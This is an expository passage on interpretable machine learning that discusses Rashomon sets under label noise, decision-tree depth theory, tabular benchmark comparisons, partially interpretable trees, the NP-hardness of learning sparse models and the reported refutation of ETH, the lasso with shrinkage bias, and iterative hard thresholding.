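The ratio can also help in choosing a model's size. As the researchers increased tree depth from one to seven, the training error typically fell at first while the ratio stayed about the same, and then the ratio fell sharply while the error barely changed. The depth where this shift occurred was often a good choice.

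### Why noise favours simple models

Many outcomes in medicine and criminal justice, such as whether a patient returns to hospital, depend partly on chance. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that this randomness leads analysts to simpler models in four steps.

The first step is that noise makes errors more variable. Suppose chance flips each outcome with probability $\eta$, which is below one half. A model with risk $R$ on the original outcomes then has risk

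$$R' = R + \eta(1 - 2R),$$

and the variance of its error on one patient is $R'(1-R')$. With $\eta = 0.2$, a risk of 10% becomes 26% and the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

Higher variance in turn allows a larger generalisation gap. If the true Rashomon set has $N$ members and $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance among them, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gap of each member is at most

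$$\frac{2\ln(N/\delta)}{3m} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\ln(N/\delta)}{m}}.$$

Increasing the variance from 0.09 to 0.19 raises the second term by almost half. Nobody can calculate this bound in practice, because $N$ and $\sigma^2$ depend on the unknown distribution, but it indicates how noise affects the gap.

In the third step, the analyst notices the gap through cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on one part of the data and tests on the rest. Complex models do badly on the new cases, so the analyst chooses a simpler class. Semenova and colleagues simulated this by adding label noise to four real datasets. The gap widened for trees of a fixed depth, and cross-validation selected shallower trees or, with boosting, fewer trees.

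Finally, the simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio, because the number of bad trees grows faster than the number of good ones with each added level. The paper proves this for full trees on binary variables, if every leaf of every good tree has a clear majority and some variables are too weak to produce a good tree on their own. In calculations on 19 datasets, the ratio fell as trees grew from depth one to seven and as linear models grew from one to four variables. A large ratio suggests that an even simpler model may do well.

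The evidence that simpler models predict as well comes from the cross-validation in the third step. The last step cannot establish this, because the Rashomon set is defined by comparing each model only with the best in its own class. A class containing a single model therefore has a ratio of 1, even if that model predicts terribly. The cross-validation result applies to the present sample size. With many more records, the estimation error would fall, and the analyst might return to the larger class.

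Label noise also enlarges the Rashomon set when the class stays the same. It multiplies every difference in risk by $1-2\eta$, so a fixed margin includes more models. At $\eta = 0.2$, for example, risks of 10% and 14% become 26% and 28.4%. Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and listed all the good trees of depth four. On average, the number of good trees rose with noise, and on most datasets the trees' predictions also became more varied. They also prove that for ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients, random noise in the input variables raises the Rashomon ratio.

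The meaning of a smaller difference depends on the source of the noise. If the outcomes themselves are random, the second model is only 2.4 points worse at predicting what will happen. If clerks recorded outcomes wrongly, it is still 4 points worse at predicting the true outcomes, but the errors in the test data make the difference look smaller.

The paper rejects the premise that black boxes are likely to be more accurate in such domains, but its results support a weaker claim. Noise shrinks a complex model's advantage and makes it harder to achieve with limited data, but need not remove it. The paper acknowledges that the evidence linking noise to Rashomon sets is mostly experimental.

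### How deep a tree has to be

Bressan and colleagues' theorem, which allows only three cases for the depth a tree needs, uses two definitions. A target rule is *approximable* by a set of simple tests if, for every distribution of patients and every $\varepsilon > 0$, some finite tree of these tests disagrees with the rule on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of patients. The rule is *interpretable* if the tree's depth can also be kept within the same bound $f(\varepsilon)$ for every distribution, whenever $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

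A medical version of one of their examples shows that a target can be approximable but not interpretable. Half of all patients have no chronic disease, and the other half have one each, spread evenly over $n$ diseases. The target is "has a chronic disease", and each test checks for one disease. A tree that tests for $d$ of the diseases misses the others, so it misclassifies a share $(n-d)/2n$ of patients. With 1,000 diseases, even an error of 40% requires 200 tests, and the number grows without limit as $n$ grows. If a single test could detect whether the patient has any chronic disease, a tree of depth one would be perfect, so the accuracy lost to sparsity depends heavily on the available inputs.

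The proof that every interpretable target needs only a constant depth assumes that the tests have finite VC dimension. The first step is to consider whether some depth $d$ achieves an error of, say, 40% under every distribution. If no depth does, then each depth fails to achieve that error under some distribution, and a suitable mixture of these distributions violates any proposed depth bound $f(\varepsilon)$.

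If some depth $d$ does achieve it, imagine a game in which one player picks a patient from a finite group and the other picks a tree of depth $d$. The minimax theorem implies that some weighted vote of such trees gives at least 60% of the weight to the right answer for every patient. Because the tests have finite VC dimension, a fixed number $r$ of trees is enough for a simple majority vote to be right for every patient. We can merge these trees into one by attaching a copy of the second to each leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to each new leaf, and so on. The merged tree has depth $rd$, which does not depend on the distribution or on $\varepsilon$. A generalisation bound extends the argument from finite groups to any distribution.

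If $d$ were 3 and the vote needed 101 trees, the merged tree could have depth 303. For tests with infinite VC dimension, the depth grows at most logarithmically in $1/\varepsilon$, and it is an open problem whether a constant depth would be enough. The theory is also pessimistic for a single hospital, because it requires a single depth limit that holds for all distributions. A small tree may work well for that hospital's patients.

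### Accuracy on tabular data

Boosted trees were the standard for tabular data until recently. Their main rivals are now tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many tables, often artificial. Such a model takes the hospital's labelled cases as input and predicts a new patient's outcome without further training.

Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, compared both kinds with more readable models on four collections of classification datasets. Their explainable boosting machine is an additive model, with one curve per input. CatBoost is a boosted-tree program and TabICLv2 a foundation model. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

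| Method | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| CatBoost | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| TabICLv2 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |

The first row gives some support for a trade-off. Logistic regression was 4 to 9 points behind CatBoost and 6 to 11 behind TabICLv2, even though it could use every input. Limiting it to ten inputs could reduce its estimation error but not its approximation error.

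The benchmark *TabArena* (2025) found a similar gap using Elo ratings, which are based on pairwise comparisons of methods on each dataset. A 400-point lead means expected odds of 10 to 1 (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). The best linear entry scored 919 and the best version of LightGBM, another boosted-tree program, scored 1,532, which implies odds of about 34 to 1 in LightGBM's favour. The best method on each dataset had on average 31% less error than the linear model and 8% less than LightGBM.

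The gap is wider when the outcome is a number. On 119 regression datasets, Eisenberg and colleagues measured the typical error as a fraction of the outcome's standard deviation. It was 0.70 for ridge regression, 0.60 for the explainable boosting machine, 0.54 for CatBoost and 0.48 for TabICLv2.

Foundation models have also continued to improve. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a model that scored 68 Elo points higher than TabICLv2 on the 142 datasets of BeyondArena and still ranked only tenth of 41 methods. The best unrestricted model in late 2026 is therefore probably further ahead of the readable ones than the table shows.

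Those who dispute the trade-off can point to the second and third rows. The explainable boosting machine was within a point of CatBoost on three of the four collections and 2 points behind on the other. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested seven interpretable classifiers on 79 datasets, including decision trees with a depth of at most six. Naive Bayes did poorly. Additive models had a slight lead, but the scores of the six remaining classifiers overlapped heavily and no stable ranking emerged. The paper also cites a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues that found strong evidence against a trade-off among additive models.

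Averages and Elo ratings are also poor guides to which method will do best on one hospital's data. Elo ratings depend on wins, whatever their margin, so a method that always wins by a tenth of a point gets a very high rating. In the table above, accuracies varied across datasets with a standard deviation of 9 to 20 points, far more than the average difference between methods. A hospital whose outcomes are noisy may well find that its simplest candidate model is as good as any. And as Rudin and colleagues argue, a team that can read its model may find and correct errors in the data, a benefit that a benchmark with fixed data cannot measure.

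The two camps are partly talking about different models. An additive model with a curve for each of 1,000 inputs can be read one curve at a time, but it is not sparse, so its good results do not show that ten coefficients would be enough. Eisenberg and colleagues included no scoring systems or small trees, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* included small trees but no random forests, ordinary boosted trees or foundation models. Even a tree of depth six can have 64 leaves. For classification from tables, the evidence suggests that readable additive models often score a point or two lower than boosted trees and somewhat further below foundation models. It does not show how much worse a model limited to ten coefficients or eight leaves would do.

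Eisenberg and colleagues also capped every training set at 1,600 rows, which favours restricted classes, so boosted trees might have a larger lead over additive models on the full data.

Their own method keeps the rules linear but loses less accuracy. It fits one linear model with a sparsity penalty for all patients, then uses TabICLv2 to find up to 400 past cases similar to the new patient and fits a linear correction to them. It came within 0.3 to 1.6 points of TabICLv2 on the four collections. On ten of the datasets, the correction raised accuracy from 76% to 90%, which shows how much a single linear rule can miss. But each patient gets a different rule, and a variable with a coefficient of zero may still have influenced the prediction by affecting which past cases TabICLv2 selected.

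### Images and text

Small models over raw inputs mostly fail on images. The same bird covers different pixels when it moves, so no short list of pixels identifies its species. There are exceptions, such as telling handwritten zeros from ones. Semenova and colleagues included this task among their 38 datasets, and very shallow trees over the pixels could fit it well. They warn, however, that their way of measuring Rashomon sets may not suit image data.

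Text has a similar problem. A few keywords may be enough to catch spam, but the meaning of most sentences depends on the order and combination of many words. When Barbiero and colleagues restricted a language model to named concepts, it predicted the next word far worse than an ordinary model. Sparse weights also make language models somewhat less capable.

A common remedy is a concept bottleneck model whose second stage is a short decision tree. A person can read the tree but not the network that detects the concepts, so only the step from concepts to prediction is restricted to the sparse class.

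### Passing some cases to a black box

A hospital could also use a small tree for the patients it handles well and a complex model for the rest. In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) let each leaf of a tree predict 0, predict 1 or defer to a black box. The tree's coverage is the share of patients for whom it makes the prediction itself. For those patients, the path through the tree fully explains the prediction, because everyone who follows the same path gets the same prediction. For the others, the tree still shows why it deferred.

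The simplest of their three algorithms trains an ordinary tree and then decides leaf by leaf. With a price $\lambda$ per deferred patient, a leaf defers if

$$\text{errors of the black box} + \lambda \times \text{patients in the leaf} < \text{errors of the majority label}.$$

Suppose a leaf holds 200 patients. The majority label misclassifies 40 of them, and the black box misclassifies 24. At $\lambda = 0.05$, the errors plus the penalty for deferring come to $24 + 0.05 \times 200 = 34$, which is less than 40, so the leaf defers to the black box. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the total is 44, so the leaf keeps its own prediction. Varying $\lambda$ gives different compromises between accuracy and coverage, but, as with penalties on nonzero coefficients, some of the best compromises may not be optimal for any value of $\lambda$.

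The other two algorithms take the black box into account while building the tree. One searches for the best tree exactly, and the other changes the rule for choosing splits. This helps less than one might expect. If the black box is equally accurate for all kinds of patients and the ordinary tree is the best one without deferral, with risk $R^*$, then the simple method's risk exceeds the lowest possible risk at the same coverage by at most

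$$R^*(1 - 2R^*) \le \tfrac{1}{8}.$$

The comparison allows mixtures of trees. For a tree that errs on 5% of patients, the limit is 4.5 percentage points. In experiments on 15 datasets, the three methods' average scores, which combine accuracy over all levels of coverage, differed by only 0.6 points. But the tree-building methods that use the black box had an advantage on an artificial dataset where the black box's accuracy varied strongly between regions.

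In the same experiments, greater interpretability came with lower accuracy. When Schwartz and colleagues raised the minimum coverage from 25% to 75%, average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.1 points, depending on the method. The trees had a maximum depth of ten and a penalty on each leaf.

Deferral hardly weakens the generalisation bound if the hospital trains the black box on separate data. Adding "defer" gives each leaf of an eight-leaf tree three possible labels instead of two, which raises the bound from 0.079 to 0.081 for the hospital's 1,000 yes-or-no variables and 5,000 cases. The black box's complexity does not affect the bound, because the black box is fixed before the tree is chosen.

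Schwartz and colleagues also applied the idea to photographs of 200 bird species. A tree of depth eight used 112 concepts detected by a network, and deferred some photographs to a second network that worked directly on the pixels. At 57% coverage, it matched the accuracy of a standard concept-based model whose final stage was a neural network with about 60,000 parameters. The black-box network predicted the other 43% of the photographs. In a hospital, the deferred patients would tend to be those whom a small tree predicts badly, and some may be the ones whose doctors most want an explanation.

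## Why the best sparse model can be hard to find

Even when a good sparse model exists, an algorithm has to find it. ERM over a small class needs fewer cases than ERM over a large one but can take far more computing time. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook example about logical formulas.

In complexity theory, an algorithm is efficient, or runs in polynomial time, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an efficient algorithm can check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm exists for any NP-hard problem (P ≠ NP), even if it can make random choices (RP ≠ NP).

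### Formulas with three terms

Suppose each patient has $n$ yes-or-no variables. A literal is a variable or its negation, such as "diabetes" or "no diabetes". A 3-term DNF formula (for "disjunctive normal form") has the form

$$h(x) = A_1(x) \vee A_2(x) \vee A_3(x),$$

where $\vee$ means "or" and each term $A_i$ is true if all of its literals are true. For example, a hospital might predict readmission for patients who have heart failure and live alone, or have diabetes and kidney disease, or are over 80 and have been admitted before. A nurse could apply this rule from memory.

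The class is small. Each variable can appear in a term, appear negated or be absent, so there are $3^n$ possible terms and at most $3^{3n}$ formulas. If some formula in the class is right about every patient, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ any formula that fits

$$m \ge \frac{3n\ln 3 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

training cases has a risk of at most $\varepsilon$. With 20 variables, a risk of 10% and 95% confidence, about 690 cases are enough.

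Finding a 3-term DNF formula that fits the training examples can be computationally hard. Pitt and Valiant proved in 1988 that, unless RP = NP, no efficient algorithm can learn the class of 3-term DNF formulas if it must return a formula from that class. The standard proof uses the NP-hard problem of colouring the points of a graph with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour.

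The proof turns the graph into patients, with one variable per point. For each point $i$, it creates a readmitted patient with $x_i = 0$ and every other variable equal to 1. For each line between $i$ and $j$, it creates a patient who was not readmitted, with $x_i = x_j = 0$ and the rest equal to 1. A valid colouring gives a formula that fits all these patients. Its "red" term requires $x_i = 1$ for every point that is not red, and the other two terms follow the same pattern. The patient for a red point satisfies the red term. The patient for a line satisfies no term, because the two ends of the line never share a colour.

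Conversely, a formula that fits gives a colouring if each point takes the colour of a term that its patient satisfies. If the patients for two joined points satisfied the same term, that term could contain no negations and neither of the two points' variables. The patient for the line between them would then satisfy it too, and the formula would be wrong about that patient. Joined points therefore get different colours, so a learner that could reliably find 3-term formulas would also solve the colouring problem.

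### The same rule as a longer formula

The problem becomes easy if the algorithm may return a different kind of formula. Writing $\wedge$ for "and", every 3-term formula is equivalent to a conjunction of clauses, where each clause takes one literal from each term and joins the three with "or":

$$h(x) = \bigwedge_{\ell_1 \in A_1} \bigwedge_{\ell_2 \in A_2} \bigwedge_{\ell_3 \in A_3} (\ell_1 \vee \ell_2 \vee \ell_3).$$

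With letters for the six conditions in the hospital's rule, this gives

$$\begin{aligned}
(a \wedge b) \vee (c \wedge d) \vee (e \wedge f) = {}& (a \vee c \vee e) \wedge (a \vee c \vee f) \wedge (a \vee d \vee e) \wedge (a \vee d \vee f) \\
{}\wedge {}& (b \vee c \vee e) \wedge (b \vee c \vee f) \wedge (b \vee d \vee e) \wedge (b \vee d \vee f).
\end{aligned}$$

The rewritten rule has 24 literals, up from six. Its first clause is "has heart failure, or has diabetes, or is over 80", and a patient must satisfy all eight clauses. If each original term had five literals, the rewritten rule would have 125 clauses.

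A simple algorithm learns the longer version by starting with every possible clause of up to three literals and deleting each one that some readmitted patient does not satisfy. It never deletes a clause of the true rule, because every readmitted patient satisfies all of them. The remaining conjunction therefore fits all the training cases, and the running time per case grows only as about $n^3$. In the example, the eight clauses above would remain even if the data included every possible patient. With fewer patients, many irrelevant clauses would remain as well.

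The longer formulas also need more data. With 20 variables there are 9,920 possible clauses, not counting those that are always true, and the same kind of bound rises from 690 cases to about 69,000. With 1,000 variables, it rises from 33,000 to about 9 billion, so "efficient" here does not mean practical. The method also assumes that the data contain no errors. If a clerk wrongly records one patient as readmitted, the algorithm may delete a clause that belongs to the true rule.

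In this example, restricting the class to 3-term formulas does not raise the approximation error, since both classes contain a perfect rule. Dziugaite and colleagues attribute the failure to optimisation error, because no efficient algorithm can reliably find a readable formula with low empirical risk.

### Choosing ten variables out of a thousand

For linear models, the hard part is choosing the support, the set of variables with nonzero coefficients. Fitting the coefficients of ten chosen variables by least squares is quick, but trying all $2.63 \times 10^{23}$ sets of ten would take about 8 million years, even at a billion fits per second. At that rate, trying every set of five would take a little over two hours.

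Natarajan proved in 1995 that finding the linear model with the fewest nonzero coefficients within a given error tolerance is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. The proof uses a problem called exact cover by 3-sets. Suppose there are $3q$ patients, all with outcome 1, and each variable equals 1 for exactly three patients and 0 for the rest. A variable covers the patients for whom it equals 1, so $q$ variables cover at most $3q$ patients. A linear model without an offset can therefore predict every outcome using only $q$ variables if they cover each patient exactly once, and not otherwise. Deciding whether such a selection exists is NP-hard. Allowing a total squared error of one half does not make the problem easier, because any patient the variables miss gets a prediction of 0 and adds an error of 1.

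Yuan and Li note that the version with a hard limit of $k$ coefficients is also NP-hard, even when the loss is convex and therefore easy to minimise without the limit. These results apply when $k$ can grow with the problem. For any fixed $k$, trying all supports takes time proportional to about $d^k$, which is polynomial in $d$ but impractical for $k = 10$.

### Less accurate predictions

NP-hardness does not by itself imply worse predictions, since an efficient algorithm might miss the best sparse model but find one that predicts almost as well. Zhang, Wainwright and Jordan (2014) prove in *Lower bounds on the performance of polynomial-time algorithms for sparse linear regression* that for some datasets no efficient algorithm can find such a model.

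They assume that the outcomes follow a linear model with at most $k$ nonzero coefficients, plus normally distributed noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The prediction error is the average squared difference between the predictions and the noise-free outcomes for the $m$ patients in the data. An algorithm with unlimited computing time can choose the best-fitting model with $k$ coefficients, and its error is at most of order

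$$\frac{\sigma^2 k \ln d}{m}.$$

For efficient algorithms that must also return at most $k$ nonzero coefficients, there are datasets on which the worst-case error is at least of order

$$\frac{\sigma^2 k^{1-\alpha} \ln d}{\gamma^2 m},$$

where $\alpha$ can be any small positive number. The constant $\gamma$ measures how distinguishable the variables are, and it is close to zero when some combination of a few variables nearly duplicates another. If $\gamma$ is 0.02, for example, the factor $1/\gamma^2$ is 2,500. The theorem leaves constants unspecified, so it does not predict a particular loss of accuracy for a hospital. The lasso, which is efficient, has an error of at most about $\sigma^2 k \ln d/(\gamma^2 m)$, so the lower bound is nearly the best possible.

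The result assumes that NP-hard problems remain hard even for algorithms that receive a limited amount of help prepared in advance for each input size (NP ⊄ P/poly). This assumption is somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, but widely believed. The theorem only covers algorithms that return a sparse model. It does not rule out an efficient algorithm that predicts better by using more than $k$ variables, just as allowing longer formulas made the DNF problem easy. When no small group of variables nearly duplicates another, $\gamma$ is not small and the lasso comes within a constant factor of the best possible error.

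### Small decision trees

Hyafil and Rivest showed in 1976 that constructing the best tree that fits a dataset perfectly is NP-hard when the tree's questions can involve more than one variable. Later proofs for ordinary trees start from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a list so that every item belongs to at least one chosen set. *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) describes the construction, in which each item becomes a readmitted patient and each set becomes a variable that equals 1 for the patients whose items are in that set. One more patient, who was not readmitted, has every variable equal to 0.

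A tree that fits these cases must separate the all-zero patient from everyone else. Each readmitted patient has to leave the all-zero patient's path at some question, so the variables on that path form a set cover. Conversely, a cover with $k$ sets gives a tree that asks about the $k$ variables one after another and has $k+1$ leaves. Finding the smallest tree therefore solves set cover, which is NP-hard.

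This proof no longer works if the learner can query the outcome of any patient it invents, because it could then query patients with only one variable equal to 1 and immediately find which variables matter. Such queries are possible when a hospital already has an accurate black box and wants to turn it into a readable tree. Koch and colleagues prove that finding the smallest tree is NP-hard even with these queries. Their proof uses rules built from graphs, and a rule needs a larger tree when more points are required to touch every line in its graph. The proof also covers learners that may err on some small constant share of patients, whereas earlier proofs required an error rate that shrinks as the problem grows.

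Finding a decision tree only slightly larger than necessary can also be hard. *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) shows that, unless RP = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a tree within any constant factor of the smallest size, even a factor of 100. The proof first establishes a small gap in tree size, then amplifies it by combining $r$ copies of the problem into one whose answer is 1 when an odd number of the copies have the answer 1. A 10% difference in tree size becomes a factor of $1.1^r$, or about 11 with 25 copies.

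The best known algorithm with a guarantee, which Ehrenfeucht and Haussler published in 1989, takes time $n^{O(\log s)}$ to learn a rule that a tree of size $s$ can represent. However, the tree it produces can have as many as $n^{O(\log s)}$ leaves, which is too many if the hospital wants a tree that people can read.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness rules out polynomial time but does not determine how much longer an algorithm needs. Researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) for more precise lower bounds. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies a conjunction of clauses with three literals each. Under ETH, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes time at least $2^{cn}$.

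In *Superpolynomial lower bounds for decision tree learning and testing*, Koch, Strassle and Tan (2022) assumed a version of ETH that also covers randomised algorithms, and derived that learning trees of size $s = n$ takes at least about $n^{\log\log s}$ time. They also showed that no algorithm can find $k$ relevant variables out of $n$ in time $n^{o(k)}$, even when the true rule is just that at least one of $k$ conditions holds. Trying every set of $k$ variables is therefore close to the fastest possible method.

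In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes OpenAI's algorithm in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. For 3-SAT, its running time is

$$(n+M)^{O(1)}\, 2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})},$$

where $M$ is the number of clauses. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a deterministic algorithm with a computer-checked proof. A deterministic algorithm counts as a randomised one that ignores its random numbers, so the version of ETH that Koch and colleagues used is false too.

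| Hardness result | Assumption | Since October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Returning a 3-term DNF formula | RP ≠ NP | stands |
| Finding the best $k$ coefficients | P ≠ NP | stands |
| Prediction gap in sparse regression | NP ⊄ P/poly | stands |
| Finding a tree within a constant factor of the smallest | RP ≠ NP | stands |
| Time $n^{\log\log s}$ for trees of size $s$ | randomised ETH | has lost its support |
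| No $n^{o(k)}$ algorithm for finding $k$ variables | randomised ETH | has lost its support |

The last two lower bounds may still be true. As Fortnow points out, the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false, and the new algorithm does not imply a faster way to learn trees or select variables. The status of an earlier bound for trees, by Alekhnovich and colleagues, is less clear. Koch and colleagues described its assumption in 2022 as the claim that SAT has no randomised "subexponential" algorithm, but in their 2024 paper as ETH. Under some definitions of "subexponential", the new algorithm is far too slow to qualify, so the bound would still stand.

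Researchers are now looking for replacements for ETH. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Bill Gasarch suggests assuming only that, for some $c$ between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{n^c}$. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) argues that an older hypothesis about satisfiability, from 1990, remains plausible. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026), on connecting points with short networks, notes that many questions ETH had settled are open again, and asks how many of the lower bounds follow from weaker hypotheses. No one seems to have published an answer for learning sparse models yet.

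The refutation has little practical effect on the search for sparse models. If we ignore the hidden constant and use base-2 logarithms, the exponent for a formula with a million variables is still $0.97n$. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method behind today's practical SAT solvers. The algorithm also offers no improvement for many other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

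### Hard cases and ordinary data

An NP-hardness proof shows that, assuming P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can find the best sparse model for every dataset, but the problem may still be easy for a particular hospital's data. The proofs use artificial patients that encode graphs and puzzles, and there is no evidence that real records resemble them. Koch and colleagues observe that greedy programs from the 1980s, which build a tree one question at a time without looking ahead, are still in everyday use and often work well.

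The difficulty of finding a small, accurate tree can depend heavily on the distribution of patients. Koch and colleagues contrast their 2023 result with an algorithm by Blanc and colleagues for the case where every combination of variables is equally likely. Using queries, that algorithm finds an accurate tree of the smallest size $s$ in time proportional to $s^{O(\log\log s)}$ times a power of $n$, which is almost polynomial. Real variables are correlated, so this guarantee does not apply to hospital data either.

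The difficulty also depends on the size of the problem. The theorems describe how running time grows as trees get larger, but a hospital may only want a tree with eight leaves. To find the best tree of depth three on 1,000 yes-or-no variables, a program can try every first question and, for each answer, every second question. This produces about 4 million groups of patients, and testing 1,000 final questions on each takes about 4 billion comparisons, which an ordinary computer can manage. Each further level multiplies the number of comparisons by about 2,000. Practical solvers reduce this work by discarding many candidates without testing them, and on some datasets they can prove that the model they return is the best.

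## Training sparse linear models, scoring systems and decision trees

A hospital that cannot fit a model to every set of ten variables can replace the limit on nonzero coefficients with a penalty that is easier to minimise, search the sparse models approximately, or use a solver that rules out most candidates without fitting them. On the same data, these approaches can return models with different variables and different coefficient sizes.

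### The lasso

The lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, replaces the number of nonzero coefficients with the sum of their absolute values. It solves

$$\min_w\ \tfrac12\|y - Xw\|_2^2 + \lambda\|w\|_1,$$

where each row of $X$ holds one patient's variables and $y$ holds the outcomes. The problem is convex, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck at a poor solution.

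The arithmetic is simplest when the inputs are orthonormal, meaning that each column of $X$ has length 1 and any two columns are perpendicular. The least-squares coefficients are then $z = X^\top y$, and the loss splits into one term per coefficient:

$$\tfrac12\|y - Xw\|_2^2 = \text{constant} + \tfrac12\sum_j (w_j - z_j)^2.$$

For a positive coefficient, the slope of $\tfrac12(w-z)^2 + \lambda w$ is $w - z + \lambda$, which is zero at $w = z - \lambda$. If $z$ lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, the cost rises in both directions from zero, so the best coefficient is exactly zero. Together with the mirror image for negative coefficients, this gives the soft-thresholding rule:

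$$w_j = \operatorname{sign}(z_j)\,\max(|z_j| - \lambda,\ 0).$$

Suppose the least-squares coefficients are 3.0, 1.2, −0.8 and 0.3. With $\lambda = 1$, the lasso returns 2.0, 0.2, 0 and 0.

The exact zeros also have a geometric explanation, shown here for the first two coefficients. The models with $|w_1| + |w_2| \le t$ form a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, and the lasso solution is the point of the diamond with the lowest loss. With orthonormal inputs, that is the point nearest to the unconstrained solution $(3.0, 1.2)$. For any $t$ up to 1.8, it is the corner $(t, 0)$, where the second coefficient is zero. A limit on the sum of squares gives a circle instead, which has no corners. The nearest point on a circle of radius 1 is about $(0.93, 0.37)$, where both coefficients are nonzero. Correlated inputs stretch the contours of the loss into ellipses, but these still often touch the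 diamond first at a corner.

### Shrinkage bias

A hard limit of two nonzero coefficients keeps 3.0 and 1.2 unchanged and sets the other two to zero. The lasso selects the same variables here but subtracts 1 from each coefficient it keeps. The table compares both results with those of ridge regression, which uses the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$. The last column gives the increase in loss over plain least squares.

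| Method | Coefficients | Increase in loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least squares | 3.0, 1.2, −0.8, 0.3 | 0 |
| At most two nonzeros | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0.37 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.8 | 2.2, 0.4, 0, 0 | 1.01 |
| Lasso, λ = 1 | 2.0, 0.2, 0, 0 | 1.37 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 1.5, 0.6, −0.4, 0.15 | 1.40 |

The lowest penalty that removes the third variable is 0.8, which also shrinks each of the other coefficients by 0.8. Because the penalty controls both the number of variables and the amount of shrinkage, the lasso cannot produce a very sparse model without shrinking the remaining coefficients heavily. Statisticians call the resulting error shrinkage bias.

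This bias can mislead a reader even when the lasso selects the right variables. The first coefficient is 2.5 times the second under least squares but ten times the second under the lasso with $\lambda = 1$, so a doctor comparing the lasso coefficients would greatly underrate the second variable.

When an analyst chooses $\lambda$ for accuracy, the bias often shows up as extra variables instead. At $\lambda = 0.25$ the coefficients are 2.75, 0.95, −0.55 and 0.05, which are close to the least-squares values, but all four variables are back. A simple repair is to let the lasso choose the variables and then reduce the shrinkage. The relaxed lasso takes a weighted average of the lasso coefficients and the least-squares coefficients on the same variables:

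$$w^{\text{relaxed}} = \gamma\, w^{\text{lasso}} + (1-\gamma)\, w^{\text{LS}}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, this gives 2.5, 0.7, 0 and 0.

### Iterative hard thresholding

Iterative hard thresholding works with the limit $\|w\|_0 \le k$ directly. Each round takes a step downhill on the loss $f$ and then sets all but the $k$ largest coefficients to zero:

$$w^{t+1} = H_k\big(w^t - \eta\,\nabla f(w^t)\big).$$

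Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $H_k$ keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values. For half the squared error, the downhill direction is $X^\top(y - Xw^t)$. In the example with orthonormal inputs, if the algorithm starts at zero with a step size of 1, the first step reaches the least-squares coefficients. $H_2$ then keeps 3.0 and 1.2, which gives the best model with two coefficients after one round.

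The same method can get stuck. Suppose it starts from the worst pair, $(0, 0, -0.8, 0.3)$, with a step size of 0.05. The downhill step gives $(0.15, 0.06, -0.8, 0.3)$, and $H_2$ then removes the two good variables, which returns the method to its starting point, so every later round is the same.

To rule out such failures, the theory needs assumptions about the inputs as well as a suitable step size. The usual assumption is the restricted isometry property, which *Iterative and greedy algorithms for the sparsity in levels model* (2021) defines through the smallest number $\delta_s$ such that

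$$(1-\delta_s)\|w\|_2^2 \le \|Xw\|_2^2 \le (1+\delta_s)\|w\|_2^2$$

for every $w$ with at most $s$ nonzero entries. If $\delta_s$ is zero, any $s$ columns are orthonormal. If it is small, they are nearly so.

*Iterative Hard Thresholding for Compressed Sensing* (2008) proves a guarantee when a closely related constant for $3k$ nonzeros is below 1/8. If the outcomes equal $Xw^*$ plus noise $e$, and $w^*$ has at most $k$ nonzeros, then after $t$ rounds

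$$\|w^* - w^t\|_2 \le 2^{-t}\|w^*\|_2 + 5\|e\|_2.$$

Ten rounds shrink the first term by a factor of about 1,000, while the second depends only on the noise. Later work relaxed the condition to $\delta_{3k} < 0.577$, which Zhao and Luo (2020) describe as the best known before they improved on it in *Improved RIP-Based Bounds for Guaranteed Performance of two Compressed Sensing Algorithms*.

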